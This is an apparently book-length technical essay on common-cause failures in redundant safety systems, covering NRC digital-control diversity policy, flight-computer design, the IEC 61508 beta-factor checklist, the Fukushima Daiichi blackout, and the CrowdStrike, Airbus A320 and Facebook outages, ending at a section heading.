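In May 2023, the commissioners approved a revision that lets applicants show that a common-cause failure is not risk significant, or that measures other than diversity will prevent it or limit its effects (Veil, 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). If the failure is risk significant and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate, the plant must still have a diverse backup. Applicants may also propose an alternative to the manual controls if the plant would be as safe without them.

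The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022) had supported the change. The committee, which advises the commissioners, also stressed the value of manual controls that do not depend on software. For example, a processor can lock up without any indication, and a manual control that works through it would fail too.

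NRC staff review applications under the agency's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), known as BTP 7-19, Revision 9. The depth of the review depends on what the system does. The system that shuts down the reactor needs a detailed assessment. A control room chiller needs a less rigorous one because plant staff can control the temperature in other ways and can shut down the plant if necessary.

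Reviewers look for identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified interactions between redundant channels. They also consider whether a shared fault could make equipment act when it should not. If a plant already has a separate system for shutting down the reactor when the main one fails, the applicant can rely on it instead of building a new backup, provided the same fault is unlikely to disable both.

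### Dissimilar flight computers

Inserting the control rods usually makes a reactor safer, so a protection computer that detects a fault in itself can trigger a shutdown. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent way to shut down safely, so its control system has to keep working.

Airbus and Boeing chose different kinds of diversity. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has five main flight-control computers of two types, built by different companies around different processors. Each computer has a control unit and a monitoring unit with separately written software. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the computer switches itself off and another takes over. If all five fail, the pilots can still control the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser mechanically.

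The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three main flight computers, each with three different processors. All nine run the same program, but Boeing used different compilers to translate the source code into processor instructions. This protects against a fault in one type of chip or compiler, but not against a mistake in the source code, which Boeing tried to prevent by careful development. The aircraft also has a simpler direct mode, in which the pilots' commands reach the control surfaces without passing through the main computers.

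Airbus's approach protects against more kinds of programming error, although experiments with independently written programs show that its two types of computer may not fail independently. Boeing's approach depends more on getting one program right and on the simpler backup mode.

Computers that run different programs can still share a less obvious dependency, such as a clock. The space shuttle had five identical computers, four running the main flight software and the fifth running different software as a backup. Wyman and Johnson describe a launch that was called off within minutes of lift-off because the four main computers appeared to have failed. The problem was clock synchronisation, and the fifth computer used the same clock.

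Aviation engineers search for such connections with three common-cause analyses. The engineering society SAE International described them in its 1996 guidelines, ARP4761, which it revised in 2023.

| Analysis | Where engineers start | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Zonal | One area of the aircraft and everything installed there | Systems that could damage each other, such as a pipe that could leak onto wiring |
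| Particular risk | One event, such as a bird strike, fire, lightning or burst tyre | Everything the event could damage, in any area |
| Common mode | Failures that the safety calculation treats as independent | Shared software, parts, requirements, manufacturing or maintenance |

In 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart, and the damage drained all three hydraulic systems. In a particular-risk analysis, engineers trace the paths that engine fragments could take and check whether any one path crosses every redundant system. They might miss such a path if they examined each area of the aircraft separately.

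Common-mode analysis would be the method most likely to catch Ariane's fault or Eastern's missing O-rings. Engineers check each place where a calculation multiplies two failure probabilities to see whether one cause could produce both failures. This gives them a list of dependencies to remove or justify rather than a probability.

### A beta factor from a checklist

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method that does produce a number. Assessors answer a list of questions about a pair of redundant channels, in eight groups:

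- physical separation;
- diversity;
- complexity and experience with the design;
- analysis of past failures;
- procedures;
- training and safety culture;
- control of the environment;
- environmental testing.

They might check whether the channels' cables follow separate routes, for example, or whether different people maintain the channels at different times. Each favourable answer earns points, and the total determines the beta factor:

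| Score | Beta for control logic | Beta for sensors, valves and other final equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

The assessor puts points in two columns. Column *X* is for measures that work better if the equipment also tests itself automatically, and column *Y* is for the rest. The score is *X* + *Y* for failures that the automatic tests can't detect and *X*(*Z* + 1) + *Y* for failures they can, where *Z* ranges from 0 to 2 and is higher for more frequent and thorough tests.

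Suppose the logic in two channels scores 40 points in column *X* and 25 in column *Y*. For undetected failures, the score is 65 and beta is 2 percent. If the tests are good enough for *Z* to be 2, the score for detected failures is 145 and beta is 0.5 percent. This adjustment makes sense if the second channel usually fails some time after the first, as with the pumps, because a quick test then gives the system time to respond.

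Engineers using the checklist must examine specific coupling factors, and they get credit for removing them. But the points and score boundaries rest largely on engineering judgement. Beta is 2 percent for a pair of logic channels that scores 69 and 1 percent for a pair that scores 71, so a single answer can halve the estimated rate of shared failures.

The beta-factor method covers only hardware. A beta factor is a fraction of a component's random failures, and the rate at which circuits wear out doesn't indicate how many errors a program contains. For software, IEC 61508 instead specifies development and testing methods, with stricter requirements for systems that must reduce risk more.

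The NRC has had similar difficulty scoring diversity. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010) includes a way to calculate how diverse a system is. In its 2024 guidance, the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

### The dispute over diverse backups

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, argued for the change that the NRC made in 2023. In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, Campbell (2022) argued for NEI that diverse backups require extra equipment, engineering and maintenance, and that the expense discourages plants from replacing obsolete controls with better digital ones. One utility reported that digital upgrades had cut reactor shutdowns associated with feedwater and turbine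 controls by 74 to 95 percent.

Campbell also pointed out that a diverse backup does not help if both systems have the same wrong requirement. Each team will build the wrong function and then confirm that it works as specified. EPRI research had found that requirements errors contributed most to the plant events it studied. NEI wanted credit for modern hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how a system could cause harm and change its requirements accordingly. In trials, researchers gave engineering teams designs without disclosing their known defects, and the teams found the defects.

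A backup can also act when it should not. If the main and backup systems can each shut down a reactor on its own, and each does so needlessly once in twenty years, a plant with both will have twice as many needless shutdowns as a plant with one. Engineers could require both systems to agree before a shutdown, but then a failure of either would prevent a necessary one.

Wyman and Johnson describe a needless shutdown caused by software at the South Texas plant. A program calculated a coolant temperature of 298°C when the true figure was 277°C. One channel was already signalling a shutdown because of maintenance, and the false reading supplied the second signal. The reactor had not yet started operating, so the error did no harm.

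The NRC's main reply concerned the limits of testing. In its 2024 guidance, the NRC explained that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, digital systems can fail in too many ways to be tested fully. Even statistical testing takes a long time. Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands takes 4,600 failure-free demands, and by the same calculation a claim of one failure in a billion hours would require more than 500,000 years of failure-free running. The test conditions would also have to match those in service. Ariane's reference units had a good record on Ariane 4, but that record did not cover Ariane 5's trajectory.

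The utility's figures don't settle this point. Feedwater and turbine controls run all the time, so their faults soon show up. A reactor protection system may go years without facing a real emergency, so fewer shutdowns in normal operation are weak evidence that it would work in one.

NEI and the NRC also disagreed about what probability of digital system failure to use in risk calculations. NEI complained that the draft guidance pushed applicants to use a probability of 1, meaning certain failure, or some other very high figure. This could distort the results when combined with the pessimistic assumptions common in fire analysis. The NRC staff replied in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that experience was too limited to support a best estimate. Reviewers could accept a figure below 1 if it was conservative and the applicant justified it.

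An applicant can sometimes show that a plant is safe enough even if its digital system always fails. Suppose an event that needs the digital system occurs once in 100 years, and the plant's other defences fail 1 time in 100. If the digital system never works, all the defences fail once in 10,000 years. If that rate is acceptable, the applicant doesn't need to estimate the software's reliability. Otherwise, the applicant has to improve the other defences or justify a lower probability of digital failure.

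NEI is right about requirements errors. Wyman and Johnson had already concluded that these caused much more trouble than coding errors, and gave this as a reason not to rely on several programs written to one specification. The NRC's policy partly addresses the problem by accepting a backup that performs a different function, which may not depend on the same requirement. Hazard analysis can find mistakes in both systems, but it can't prove that none remain. Campbell described diversity and hazard analysis as complementary, and the 2023 policy lets applicants use them together.

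### What the US records can and cannot estimate

Better data on digital failures could narrow the disagreement. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) examined two sets of US records for the NRC. The first contained 1,580 reports of safety-significant events from 2016 to 2023, of which 43 involved digital systems. Hardware caused 23 of these and software caused 20. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about 5.6 percent of the total.

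The digital share of these reports rose from 1.4 percent in 2016 to 5.6 percent in 2023, mostly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. The number of digital events rose only from five to eight. The researchers also did not know how many digital devices the plants had in each year.

The second set, from a broader industry database, contained 636 potentially digital failures from 1997 to 2023. Many were in radiation monitors and plant computers that do not directly protect the reactor. The cause was unknown for 89 percent of the hardware failures and 61 percent of the software failures.

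Analysts can use these records to identify which failures to include in a risk model, such as a frozen processor, a lost connection or a wrong output. They can't yet use them to routinely estimate how often a digital component fails, because the records don't consistently give the number of devices, their hours of operation or the number of times they had to work. The records are no better for estimating how often redundant channels fail together.

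Earlier studies have the same limitation. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, the full report on the project, reviews an EPRI study of events from 1987 to 2006. Of 49 events in safety-related digital systems, 27 involved a defect common to redundant channels, but none disabled a whole system. One software defect in a self-testing feature could have done so by blocking the signal to start emergency cooling, though operators could have started the cooling by hand.

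This record is encouraging, but its value depends on how often the systems had to work. If they had responded correctly to 1,000 real demands, the probability of failure per demand could still be as high as about 1 in 330, at 95 percent confidence. With 100,000 demands, the upper limit would be about 1 in 33,000. EPRI noted that safety systems receive few real demands, and that the databases record failures but seldom successes.

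Some researchers have tried to make up for the missing data with models. Shorthill and colleagues, for example, adapted the beta-factor method to software. The NRC's report reviews another method, developed with US Department of Energy funding, and criticizes its use of a hypothetical range of beta factors. The report calls such assumptions unsuitable for licensing decisions, which need evidence from real equipment.

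Liu and colleagues also distinguish two problems that people often call digital common-cause failure. In the first, redundant digital channels fail together, as Ariane's reference units did. In the second, one digital failure affects several other systems, as when a single controller operates both a pump and a valve. Ma and colleagues point out that the second does not fit the usual definition of common-cause failure. Analysts can put the shared controller in the fault tree, as they would a shared switchboard, so they don't need a beta factor for it. They still need a probability for redundant channels failing together, which they cannot get from the US records.

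## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from outside electricity. Less than an hour later, a tsunami left only one of the plant's thirteen emergency diesel generators able to supply power. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the parliamentary inquiry's report, *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012).

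The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant, which had six reactors. When the earthquake struck at 14:46, Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. The other three were already out of service for inspection. The shaking brought down a transmission tower and damaged a substation, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014). A backup line from another power company could not feed Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. The emergency generators started within about a minute, and cooling continued normally until the tsunami arrived.

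### Thirteen generators near the sea

TEPCO measures heights at the plant from a baseline about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. On that scale, the ground was at 10 metres around Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres around Units 5 and 6. The seawater pumps, which cooled the reactors' emergency systems and ten of the generators, stood by the shore at 4 metres.

TEPCO originally designed the plant for a sea level of 3.1 metres, which a tsunami from Chile had produced at a nearby port in 1960. It raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, and adapted the pumps each time. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)* (2011) estimates that the 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high near the shore. The water was up to 5.5 metres deep around most of Units 1 to 4, and up to 1.5 metres deep around Units 5 and 6.

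| Generators | Cooled by | Location | Did the generator itself flood? | Could it still supply power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six at Units 1–4 | Seawater | Turbine building basements | Yes | No |
| One each for Units 2 and 4 | Air | Ground floor of a shared fuel-storage building | No | No |
| Two at Unit 5 | Seawater | Turbine building basement | No | No |
| Two at Unit 6 | Seawater | Basement of the reactor building's annex | No | No |
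| One at Unit 6 | Air | Ground floor of a separate building | No | Yes |

Only six of the thirteen generators flooded. Another six were useless because the water had disabled something else they needed.

The generators were in the basements partly to protect them from earthquakes. Japanese plants stood on bedrock, and their designers put heavy machines on the lowest floor so that they would shake less. This made the generators easier to flood. The Japan Times reported that Yukiteru Naka, a former General Electric engineer who had worked on three of the units, had wondered since at least the mid-1980s why the generators and batteries were still in the basements. Many of his colleagues wondered the same thing.

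### The minutes after 15:35

The largest wave reached the plant at about 15:35. TEPCO's *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami* uses alarm records and data recorders to reconstruct what followed. Unit 4 has no such records because TEPCO was replacing the unit's recorders. "Switchgear" here means the cabinets of circuit breakers that connect generators to the equipment they supply.

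| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:36–15:37 | Unit 1 loses the first of its two emergency supply lines as water reaches its switchgear |
| 15:36:20 | Current from generators at Units 2, 3 and 5 starts to rise, probably because flooded seawater pumps are straining |
| 15:37:00 | Seawater pumps at Units 2 and 5 cut out |
| 15:37:40 | Unit 2's water-cooled generator disconnects |
| 15:38:40 | Unit 3's first generator stops supplying power |
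| 15:39:30 | Unit 3's second generator disconnects |
| 15:40:00 | Both of Unit 5's generators disconnect |
| 15:40:40 | Unit 2's air-cooled generator disconnects |

A water-cooled generator overheats without its seawater pump, so a protective relay shuts it down when the pump's pressure falls. The relay's delay was 60 seconds at Units 2 and 5 and 10 seconds at Unit 3. Unit 2's generator disconnected 40 seconds after a neighbouring pump cut out. This fits the explanation well, since the generator's own pump may have failed slightly before the neighbouring one.

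The other units fit this explanation less well. If pressure had fallen at 15:37:00, the relays would have shut down Unit 5's generators at 15:38:00, two minutes before the generators actually disconnected. The weight of the water may have kept the pressure up for a while, or water may have short-circuited the generators' control panels. TEPCO couldn't determine which. Neither possibility requires water to have reached the generators, and investigators found no flood marks in Unit 5's generator room.

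Unit 3's first generator failed differently, with its voltage collapsing before its circuit breaker opened. TEPCO suggests that seawater entered the engine through a low air intake on the seaward side. The second generator's intake was higher, and it ran for almost a minute longer. One root cause can therefore disable similar machines in different ways, and a fix that prevents one kind of damage may not prevent the others.

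Unit 2's air-cooled generator needed no seawater. At 15:40:40 its current spiked, which indicated a short circuit in the switchgear, and its breaker opened. The generator then recovered its voltage and ran for some time without supplying power.

The parliamentary commission suspected that the earthquake had caused some of these failures. Unit 1's first supply line had failed a minute or two before its second, a gap the commission found hard to attribute to the tsunami. Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, used newly released recorder data in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) to place the first line's failure within the minute before 15:36:59, roughly when the water reached the building. It concluded that water had short-circuited contacts low in that line's switchgear. The second line's switchgear was harder for the water to reach.

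TEPCO's timings support the conclusion that the tsunami caused the blackout. In general, the farther the water had to travel to reach a piece of equipment, the later that equipment failed. Unit 1's switchgear failed unusually early, but it stood next to a loading entrance where workers had left a protective door open when they evacuated after the earthquake. The evidence for this conclusion is strong, although exactly how each piece of equipment failed is partly inferred.

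### What the backups had in common

The generators differed in cooling and location, but the tsunami could reach them through several coupling factors:

| Coupling factor | What failed through it | What escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Location in low rooms with openings to the flood | Six generators at Units 1–4 | The other seven generators |
| Cooling water from pumps at 4 metres | All ten water-cooled generators | The three air-cooled generators |
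| Switchgear within reach of the water | All high-voltage switchgear at Units 1–5 | One of Unit 6's emergency supply lines |
| Battery power distributed from the lowest floors | Battery supplies at Units 1, 2 and 4 | Supplies at Units 3, 5 and 6 |
| An assumed maximum wave of 6.1 metres | Flood protection across the site | Equipment that was high or sealed enough anyway |

A generator is useful only if its engine, cooling and switchgear all work. Its flood limit is therefore the lowest water level that disables any of them:

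limit of one generator = lowest of (engine, cooling, switchgear)

A reactor with several generators keeps power as long as one of them works, so it can withstand as much as its most resilient generator can.

At Unit 2, the water-cooled generator depended on seawater pumps that could withstand a tsunami of only about 6 metres. The air-cooled generator did not need these pumps, so its limit was about 10 metres, the ground level at which water could start to enter the buildings and run down to the switchgear. An 8-metre tsunami would probably have disabled only the water-cooled generator. But at 13 metres air cooling made no difference, because the switchgear for both generators was in basements that flooded.

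Moving the air-cooled generator's switchgear upstairs might not have been enough. Power for much of Unit 2 also had to pass through a second set of switchgear in the turbine building's basement, which probably flooded too. TEPCO concluded that the necessary equipment at Units 1 to 5 could not have received electricity even if the generators and the outside power lines had been working.

Unit 6 also had emergency switchgear in a basement, but its air intakes were above the water and no underground ducts led in. Its air-cooled generator kept running. Nothing at Unit 5 could supply the power it needed, so workers connected it to Unit 6 by cable. The plant had prepared for this connection before the accident, and workers finished it at 05:00 the next morning. The generator then supplied both reactors, which reached a safe shutdown.

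Batteries were the last built-in source of electricity for instruments and control valves. At Units 3, 5 and 6, the panels that distributed battery power were half a floor above the lowest basement and stayed dry. Operators at Unit 3 could therefore monitor and control its steam-driven cooling until the batteries ran down. Fuel damage began on the evening of 11 March at Unit 1 and on the morning of 13 March at Unit 3.

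Batteries explain only part of the difference. Unit 2 lost its battery supply but avoided fuel damage until the evening of 14 March, because a steam-driven pump that was already running happened to keep working for almost three days. The parliamentary commission called this one of several strokes of luck.

At Unit 1, the loss of battery power disabled the isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam from the reactor condensed in pipes that ran through a tank of water, and the condensed water flowed back by itself. The system's control logic closed its valves if a pipe broke, and the loss of power produced the same signal as a broken pipe, so the valves closed. With no working instruments, the operators at first assumed the system was still running.

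### Three plants that avoided a meltdown

The same tsunami struck three other nuclear plants on the coast. The figures below come mainly from TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) and from Okamoto (2012), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*. They are approximate, partly because the plants measure height from different baselines.

| Plant | Latest estimate before 2011 | Actual tsunami | Ground at the main buildings | Power that survived |
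|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1–4 | 6 m | 13 m | 10 m | None |
| Fukushima Daini | 5 m | 9 m | 12 m | One outside line and 3 of 12 generators |
| Onagawa | 14 m | 13 m | 14 m, after sinking 1 m | One outside line and some generators |
| Tokai Daini | 6 m | 6 m | 9 m | 2 of 3 generators |

TEPCO also owned Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres to the south, and its tsunami estimate for that site was almost as inaccurate. The wave disabled seven of the eight seawater systems that removed heat from the reactors. Water also ran up a road at the southern end of the site and flooded all three of Unit 1's generators. But one outside power line survived the earthquake, and most of the switchgear survived the tsunami. Operators could still read their instruments and pump in water, which gave them about three days to restore normal cooling.

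The outside line was crucial because Units 1 and 2 at Daini had no working generators. If the earthquake had cut that line too, they would have needed power from Units 3 or 4, as Unit 5 at Daiichi needed it from Unit 6. Daini was also lucky to be hit by a smaller wave. TEPCO's analysis suggests that the peaks of several waves arrived together at Daiichi but not at Daini.

The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Daiichi and faced a wave just as high. In 1970, its owner, Tohoku Electric, had estimated that a tsunami would reach only 2 to 3 metres, but it built the plant on ground 14.8 metres high. Later estimates rose to 13.6 metres, close to the height of the 2011 wave. The high ground protected the plant even though the first estimate was far too low. Some water still came in through underground trenches and disabled two of Unit 2's generators.

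Tokai Daini lost all outside power. Its owner had raised the walls around the seawater pumps in 2007, after Ibaraki Prefecture produced a higher tsunami estimate. One pump still flooded, which disabled a generator, but the other two generators could supply enough power to cool the reactor. Okamoto attributes the leaks at both Onagawa and Tokai Daini to inadequate sealing.

Every plant lost some equipment, and each survived through a different combination of ground height, sealing and outside power. Each also still had working switchgear, without which it could not have used its remaining power supplies.

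### Whether TEPCO could have foreseen it

Fukushima Daiichi had flooded before, in October 1991, when seawater leaked from a corroded pipe into Unit 1's turbine building and disabled an emergency generator. By the time of the 2011 tsunami, TEPCO had fitted barriers and watertight doors against leaks from neighbouring rooms. But the tsunami water came in through air intakes above those defences, and the watertight generator rooms held it in.

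External flooding had already disabled redundant safety equipment at the Blayais plant in France in December 1999, when a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the plant's dykes. The water flooded underground rooms at two reactors, disabling one of Unit 1's two sets of essential cooling-water pumps and the emergency injection pumps at both units. The reactors remained safe, and France reviewed the flood protection at all its nuclear plants. The flood showed how quickly water can spread between rooms that designers treat as separate, although it gave TEPCO no evidence of how high a tsunami might be.

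In July 2002, the Japanese government's earthquake research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's northern Pacific coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008, TEPCO calculated the tsunami such an earthquake would cause at the plant by moving a model of an 1896 earthquake from farther north to the sea off Fukushima. The calculated wave was 8.4 to 10.2 metres high at the plant's water intake. On the south side of the site, the water reached 15.7 metres, far above the ground the buildings stood on.

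In July 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, who managed its nuclear facilities, decided to keep using the existing estimate and to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which had written the industry's method for estimating tsunamis, to study the question. TEPCO made the request in June 2009. When the tsunami struck, the study was still under way and Yoshida was in charge of Fukushima Daiichi.

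TEPCO defended this decision in its June 2012 report. No large earthquake had been recorded along the part of the trench off Fukushima, so engineers had no established model of one there. TEPCO also regarded the society's method as conservative. Calculations based on two prefectures' earthquake models had given waves of only about 5 metres. The 2011 earthquake was also much larger than the one in the government body's warning, because several sections of the fault moved together.

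The National Diet of Japan's commission rejected this defence. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulators. It said TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total blackout. It said they also knew that a wave above the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and lead to fuel damage. The regulator, it said, knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but gave the company no specific instructions.

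*Lessons From Fukushima* compared four investigations into the accident and found that they generally identified the same fundamental problems, although TEPCO's differed on some points. TEPCO soon changed its position, and in October 2012 its internal reform task force admitted that "it was possible to take action" on the earlier tsunami estimates, according to CBS News' *Japan utility*. The company had feared the political, economic and legal consequences.

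Courts have been more cautious. In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to people who had fled. The majority reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the real tsunami, which was larger and came from a wider range of directions. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight buildings could have prevented the accident. In 2025, the court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive on charges of criminal negligence.

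TEPCO could have prepared for flooding without predicting this particular wave, which it arguably could not have done. Even the lowest wave in the calculation based on the 1896 earthquake was 8.4 metres high, more than 2 metres above the level to which TEPCO had protected its pumps and enough to threaten all ten water-cooled generators. The company also knew what would happen if water reached the buildings. While it waited for a better estimate, it could have sealed the switchgear rooms or kept spare batteries and a mobile generator on higher ground. Those measures would have cost much less than a sea wall, and their value depended much less on the exact height of the wave.

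### Rules and equipment since the accident

Japan's new safety rules took effect in July 2013 and apply to existing reactors as well as new ones. Operators must reassess the largest tsunami their site could face and keep it out with walls, watertight doors or both. They must also prepare for those defences to fail, with additional power sources, longer-lasting batteries, and mobile pumps and generators stored in separate places.

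At its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on Japan's west coast, TEPCO has made important rooms watertight, put air-cooled generator trucks on high ground, and added battery power on the upper floors of the reactor buildings. These measures address the weaknesses in location, cooling and batteries separately, so misjudging a tsunami should no longer defeat all the safeguards at once.

American plants already had some equipment of this kind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had ordered them to prepare for fires and explosions that might destroy a large part of a plant. The parliamentary commission thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if Japan's regulator had passed these measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. The measures were designed for terrorist attacks, but a portable pump can cool a reactor no matter what disabled the installed pumps.

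In March 2012, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for losing all AC power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site at once. The industry's response, called FLEX, has three stages. Operators first rely on installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally bring in more from national centres in Memphis and Phoenix. Each site keeps at least one more set of portable equipment than it has reactors, and stores the sets in protected buildings or far enough apart that a single tornado should not destroy them all.

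FLEX planners assume that a plant has lost power and cooling, then work out how to restore them. The plan can therefore help after a flood, a fire or an event nobody predicted. It also lets operators prepare before experts agree on how large a tsunami could be.

Operators still need to predict hazards to some extent when they decide where to store the equipment and how strong its building should be. The NRC's permanent rule, from 2019, requires reasonable protection against natural events as severe as those assumed in the plant's original design. Two of the five commissioners had wanted the rule to also require protection against the hazards in newer estimates. Plants had already assessed their FLEX plans against newer flood estimates under earlier NRC requirements, but the rule lets the installed and portable equipment both depend on the original design's assumptions.

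Portable equipment also depends on the same roads, workers and connection points. At Fukushima, debris blocked the roads, and the tsunami had carried a fuel tank almost 12 metres wide onto one of them. Flooded switchgear left few places to connect the power trucks TEPCO sent. A FLEX generator needs at least one working connection point, so US plants provide alternatives. In a regional disaster, several reactors may need the same crews and deliveries at once.

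Failures that affect several reactors can add significantly to the estimated risk of an incident, but US analysts have limited data on them. Idaho National Laboratory's planned search for events across whole sites should provide more data, and Ma and colleagues expect it to yield separate alpha factors for equipment at neighbouring reactors. The search should help with causes that recur, such as repeated maintenance errors or debris in a shared intake. It is unlikely to provide a useful rate for floods like Fukushima's, so analysts will still have to estimate that rate from each site's history.

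## Shared software updates and hosting, 2021 to 2026

A tsunami can disable neighbouring reactors on the same coast, but computers can fail together even on different continents if they install the same update or depend on the same service. That service may be a login system, a cloud provider or the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into servers' numerical addresses. Companies keep backup machines in case hardware breaks, but the backups usually need the same updates and services as the machines they replace.

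### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon's sensor runs inside the core of Windows, where an error can crash the machine. In 2024, CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small files of detection rules to all customers at once, and they could not delay these files.

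CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explain how one of these files crashed millions of computers:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor, version 7.11, that could use a new kind of rule. The definition of the rule listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The automated tests put a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.
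3. A stress test in March did not expose the mismatch either. The first four rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, also had wildcards there, and they worked.
4. In July, CrowdStrike wrote a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. A checking program approved it, because it compared the rule with the definition, which listed 21 fields.
5. CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. Sensors that received it looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

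These successes were much weaker evidence than their number suggests. The tests and the four earlier rules never used the 21st field, so they couldn't have revealed the fault. The checking program examined a rule that used that field, but it relied on the definition that contained the mistake. Loading the new file into a single real sensor would have exposed the problem, but CrowdStrike had not done so because it trusted the checking program and the earlier results.

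CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Redundant machines failed together because they ran the same sensor and received the same file. Windows computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected. In this case, a switched-off backup was safer than one already running, which engineers often prefer because it can take over fastest.

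Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and recovered later than other airlines. In *Delta expects $380 million in lost sales from the CrowdStrike outage*, Schlangenstein (2024) reported a letter in which Delta's lawyer said that the update had hit 37,000 of the airline's computers and that about 60 percent of its most important applications, including backups, depended on Windows and CrowdStrike. Microsoft's lawyer called Delta's account false and suggested that the airline's key system probably ran on other companies' technology (Fortune, 2024). Both letters came from a dispute over who should pay, so they are poor evidence of why Delta took so long to recover.

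Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. The sensor starts early in the Windows start-up sequence, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. In *KB5042421*, Microsoft told users to start each machine in safe mode, find the file and delete it by hand. Computers with encrypted drives could also require a recovery key, and some organisations couldn't access their keys because of the same outage, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Microsoft released a tool that automated the deletion, but somebody still had to start each machine from a USB drive or similar device. At fifteen minutes a machine, Delta's 37,000 computers would have needed 9,250 hours of work. About 99 percent of sensors were back online after ten days.

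### One software version on thousands of aircraft

On 28 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) for the Airbus A320 family's elevator aileron computer, one of its two types of main flight-control computer. According to the Federal Register, an A320 had pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost a little height, with the autopilot still engaged. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reported that Airbus's analysis found intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed, and that about 6,000 aircraft required a fix.

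The coupling factor was a shared version of the computer. A later EASA directive (2026) lists the affected version as L104 and accepts the earlier L103+ as a replacement. According to ch-aviation (2025), the fix on newer aircraft was essentially to reverse a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while older aircraft needed new hardware.

Radiation corrupts data in one computer at a time, so the aircraft did not all fail together, unlike the computers of CrowdStrike's customers, where a faulty file had the same effect on every copy of the software. But a period of intense radiation would have raised the risk for every aircraft with L104 at once, and airlines had only until 30 November to fix them all. Aircraft that had never received L104 kept flying, and airlines could fix the others quickly because an older version was available that the regulator already trusted.

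### Recovery tools that needed the failed network

A shared service can cause the same kind of failure without any update. On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected all its data centres from one another and from the internet. Facebook (2021) explains in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* that the command responsible was meant to measure spare capacity on its backbone, the private network between its data centres. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM found it alarming that such a tool could be a single point of failure.

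Facebook's smaller sites answered DNS queries from the rest of the internet, and each site stopped advertising its address if it couldn't reach the data centres. This rule works well when one site has a bad connection, because traffic goes to the others. On that day every site lost its connection and stopped advertising its address, although the DNS servers still worked. The two reference units on Ariane 5 followed a similar rule, and each shut itself down when it detected an error. Both rules work only if the fault is local and another working site or unit can take over.

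Engineers then found that both the normal route into the data centres and the separate emergency network were down. Without DNS, many of their diagnostic tools didn't work either. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down. The company had never rehearsed losing the backbone, but its frequent drills for losing a data centre or a whole region helped it restart services without a surge that might have caused new crashes.

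### Three updaters and one empty record

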